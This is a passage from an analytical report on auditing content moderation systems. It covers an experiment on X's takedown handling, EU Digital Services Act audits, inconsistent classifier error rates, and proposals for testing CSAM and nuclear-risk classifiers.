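A field experiment can also test how a platform handles complaints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist and posted each picture on X from ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the 50 posts for breach of copyright and the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed every post in the copyright group within about 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts behind them. It had removed none of the other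 25 posts after three weeks.

Both groups contained the same pictures, so the content cannot explain the difference. Luck is unlikely to explain it either. X seems to have handled all the copyright reports about each woman together, so the 25 removals may represent only five decisions. Even so, if X had chosen five of the ten batches at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of choosing exactly the five copyright batches.

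However, the two forms differed in more than their legal basis. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented person does not have, so an identity check could have delayed those reports. The experiment also does not show whether software or a person handled them.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author's conclusion that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". The Take It Down Act now puts legal pressure behind nudity reports too, with penalties of $53,088 per violation, so repeating the experiment could show whether X has changed. The lead author also warns that fast removals may cause "collateral damage". The experiment supports this concern, because X took down 25 pictures in response to requests that gave invented names and random addresses. Someone making a false claim could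 probably have had a lawful picture removed just as quickly.

### The EU's compulsory audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant remedies for the old problem that nobody could verify what platforms disclosed.

The overall opinions in Digital Services Act (DSA) audits are a poor guide to how well platforms comply. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits, of which 19 ended in a negative overall opinion. Yet the auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual obligations. A negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. If each obligation had an independent 6% chance of failing, a platform with 60 obligations would have about a 2% chance of avoiding a negative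 overall opinion. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in how people see these audits.

Auditors have also differed in how they treat provisions under investigation. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives X a negative overall opinion because BDO could not test ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating. BDO would otherwise have chosen "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation, and their auditor gave no overall opinion.

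The audits come closest to judging moderation under Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. According to KPMG, 74% of the opinions on it were positive and 26% were positive with comments. But auditors based their conclusions mostly on procedures and controls they had examined under other articles. A positive opinion therefore does not mean that an auditor took a random sample of automatically deleted posts and agreed with the deletions. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) weighs the pros and cons of adding sampling and legal analysis of content to these audits.

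Platforms also help to set the benchmarks they are audited against. BDO lists interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks among X's responsibilities, and warns that a different but acceptable benchmark can give a materially different result. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is critical of the first round but counts the published benchmarks among the round's useful disclosures, because readers can at least see what a platform measured itself against.

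The percentages in these audits can also mislead. Google (2025) explains that its auditor, EY, would find a failure if a control worked for less than 95% of the period or if errors exceeded 5%. The 5% limit applies to breaches of the audit criteria, not to the share of lawful posts that a classifier may flag. For example, EY's negative finding on one of YouTube's hate speech commitments concerned two notices that YouTube took longer to process than its own benchmark allowed. The notices came from trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose reports get priority. Google replied that YouTube had improved the process in March 2025, but EY had not tested the new version. Neither the finding nor the reply concerns whether the reported posts were illegal.

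According to Meta (2024), three of the five adverse findings in its first audits were requests that its transparency reports include more information, such as a breakdown by type of violation.

### Comparing two platforms' error rates

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the error figures from eight platforms' first standardised reports. Two video platforms reported these figures for automated moderation in the second half of 2025:

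| | TikTok | YouTube (user content) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 86.4% |
| Recall | 93.8% | 0.15% |
| Implied share of violations in the test | 96% | 1.1% |

TikTok's recall looks about 600 times better than YouTube's. The last row, which the platforms did not report, shows why that comparison is worthless. If accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R* all come from the same set of items, the share of violations in that set must be

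share = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*) / *P*]

Dividing the number of errors per item by the number of errors per violation gives the share of test items that broke the rules. By this calculation, nearly everything in TikTok's test broke the rules, while YouTube's test looked more like ordinary traffic. TikTok may have tested its system on posts already flagged as suspicious, in which case its recall would leave out violations that had not been flagged.

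YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content can hardly be the share of all violations that it correctly removed by automatic means, either. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If only a tenth of these were correct automatic removals, a recall of 0.15% would imply that users posted two billion violations in six months. YouTube separately reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts.

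Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy cannot all come from the same set of items. With precision of 94% and recall of 95%, accuracy must be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged each figure over different groups. An auditor could find such contradictions with a calculator, and a regulator could reject the report until the company explained them.

The template can cause confusion because it includes "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on content the filter did not remove. Platforms must describe their methods but do not have to use the same one.

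EY had advised YouTube to report by official language, and the new template required it, but Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat reported by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Counts of moderation actions also differed between official sources. For YouTube's own-initiative actions against user content that broke its terms, the count in its report was about 175 times the count in the EU's database of individual decisions.

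### Tests by the holder of restricted data

Testing a CSAM classifier from outside is harder because few people may lawfully possess the test images. In April 2026, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, would keep a fixed collection of verified material. Developers would submit their classifiers without seeing the images and receive results broken down by content type, demographic group and origin.

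Every classifier would face the same images, so a recall of 80% for one and 60% for another could be compared fairly. According to the proposal, there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, so one server could test them all. OpenAI's model card, by contrast, gives results for a single developer's classifier. Like OpenAI's test set, the collection would contain only material that somebody had already found, so it could not replace tests on a platform's own traffic.

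The operator would also have to limit how often developers submit. Suppose a company submits 20 slightly different versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 80%, to a test with 1,000 abusive images. The best will typically score about 82% by luck, and the company could publish that result.

Publishing a classifier's weaknesses could help abusers evade detection. The authors reply that computer security experts advise against relying on secrecy, because attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should have several layers of protection. This is a good argument for telling platforms where a classifier fails, but a weaker one for telling everyone, particularly when a platform has no second layer.

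In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies such as the IWF to test whether AI models can generate CSAM. Without this permission, a tester who succeeded in generating an image would risk committing a crime. The government said experts would help design safeguards for the testers and the material. The tests would show whether a model and its filters can resist deliberate attempts to produce abuse images, but not how often the filters block lawful requests.

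Sometimes even the definition of the category is restricted. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. Much of what makes such a conversation dangerous is secret, so the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share. Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, so the partners tested the classifier on invented ones. It caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones.

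A classifier that makes no mistakes on a small test can still make many in use. If the test had 100 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, the rule of three would let us conclude only that the false positive rate was probably below 3%. If one real conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms for each true one. After release, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, and Anthropic used a second system to review flagged conversations together and correct such mistakes.

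Anthropic could not check whether the agency's list left out something important, and neither can anyone else without a security clearance. This difficulty comes from secrecy rather than vagueness, since the agency presumably knows which technical details it considers dangerous. For obscenity, no government office has an exact definition, even a secret one.

### Auditing the process

An auditor who cannot judge thousands of posts can still examine how a company produced its labels. For incitement to hatred, the auditor could compare the labelling instructions with the statute, element by element, and ask a lawyer about anything the instructions add. A careful reader of Cisco's first harassment document might have questioned its exclusion of political criticism before anyone trained a classifier.

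An auditor can find a problem just as easily by checking records of who the annotators were. If a company claims that its labels reflect community standards in Tennessee but all its annotators live abroad, the auditor can object without calculating a kappa. If the annotators do come from the right population, a second panel from the same place can relabel a sample without seeing the first panel's answers.

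The most useful record of a threshold is dated and includes who chose it, why, and on what evidence. It shows whether the company chose the threshold before or after seeing the test results. A company that tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how well its filter works.

Appeals can sometimes prove that a filter missed its target, even though most people never appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows how. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal. If every restoration corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Some posts may have been restored by mistake or for another reason, such as new evidence, but the platform still missed its target unless these make up more than about 36% of restorations.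 Wrongful removals that were never appealed can only make the true error rate higher.

Confirmed reports put a similar upper limit on recall. If a platform correctly removed at most a million posts and removed another 140,000 only after users reported them, its recall was at most 88%. The million must include violating posts removed by every route, or the limit will be too low.

Both checks can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because a platform that restores few posts may make few mistakes or may reject good appeals. The checks also need a target that the platform set in advance, which the DSA does not require. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, acknowledge that companies would be tempted to set lax targets, and suggest requiring them to publish the figure they use internally. Their paper is purely theoretical, but the records for such checks exist on a large scale. It cites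 a European Commission figure of about 165 million decisions that users contested through platforms' own complaint systems over two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them.

Appeals reveal more when people can use them easily. In KPMG's comparison, 43% of the audits gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about their notice and how to challenge the decision. HateAid (2025), a group that campaigns against online abuse, found incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure. An auditor should therefore check that the appeals process works before drawing conclusions from a low number of appeals.

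### What audits leave unsettled

At best, an audit can show how well a classifier agrees with a given set of labels, on one sample and at one threshold. To show that those labels match what courts would decide, the auditor would need verdicts on the same posts for the same offences. Even a panel of judges could not fully replace those verdicts, because it would see only what the auditor provided. Hartmann and colleagues' datasets record what annotators considered hateful or toxic, and DSA auditors mostly test procedures.

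Audit results also go out of date. Hartmann and colleagues ran two of their experiments in the spring of 2024 and again that summer. The results were consistent, which is good evidence that the services were stable for a few months. But Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not give full information about their models and updates, so a customer could not be sure that the audited version was still running. New slang or a new kind of image can change the error rates even if the model stays the same. BDO similarly warns that compliance can deteriorate after the period its audit covered. Repeating a test after each update would help with changes to the model, but the test items would need updating too.

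Finally, an auditor can measure the balance between false positives and false negatives but cannot show that it is the right one. Hartmann and colleagues urged Google to recalibrate its service because it flagged so many harmless texts. They acknowledged that Google might have chosen this deliberately for customers whose moderators check every flag, but feared that moderators would trust the software too much. Google says in its documentation that customers "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy", which leaves them to choose the threshold and take the blame for it. Declaring a target does not show that the balance is right either. A platform that allowed 20% of its removals to be wrong could pass every check on that target while deleting one lawful post for every four unlawful ones.
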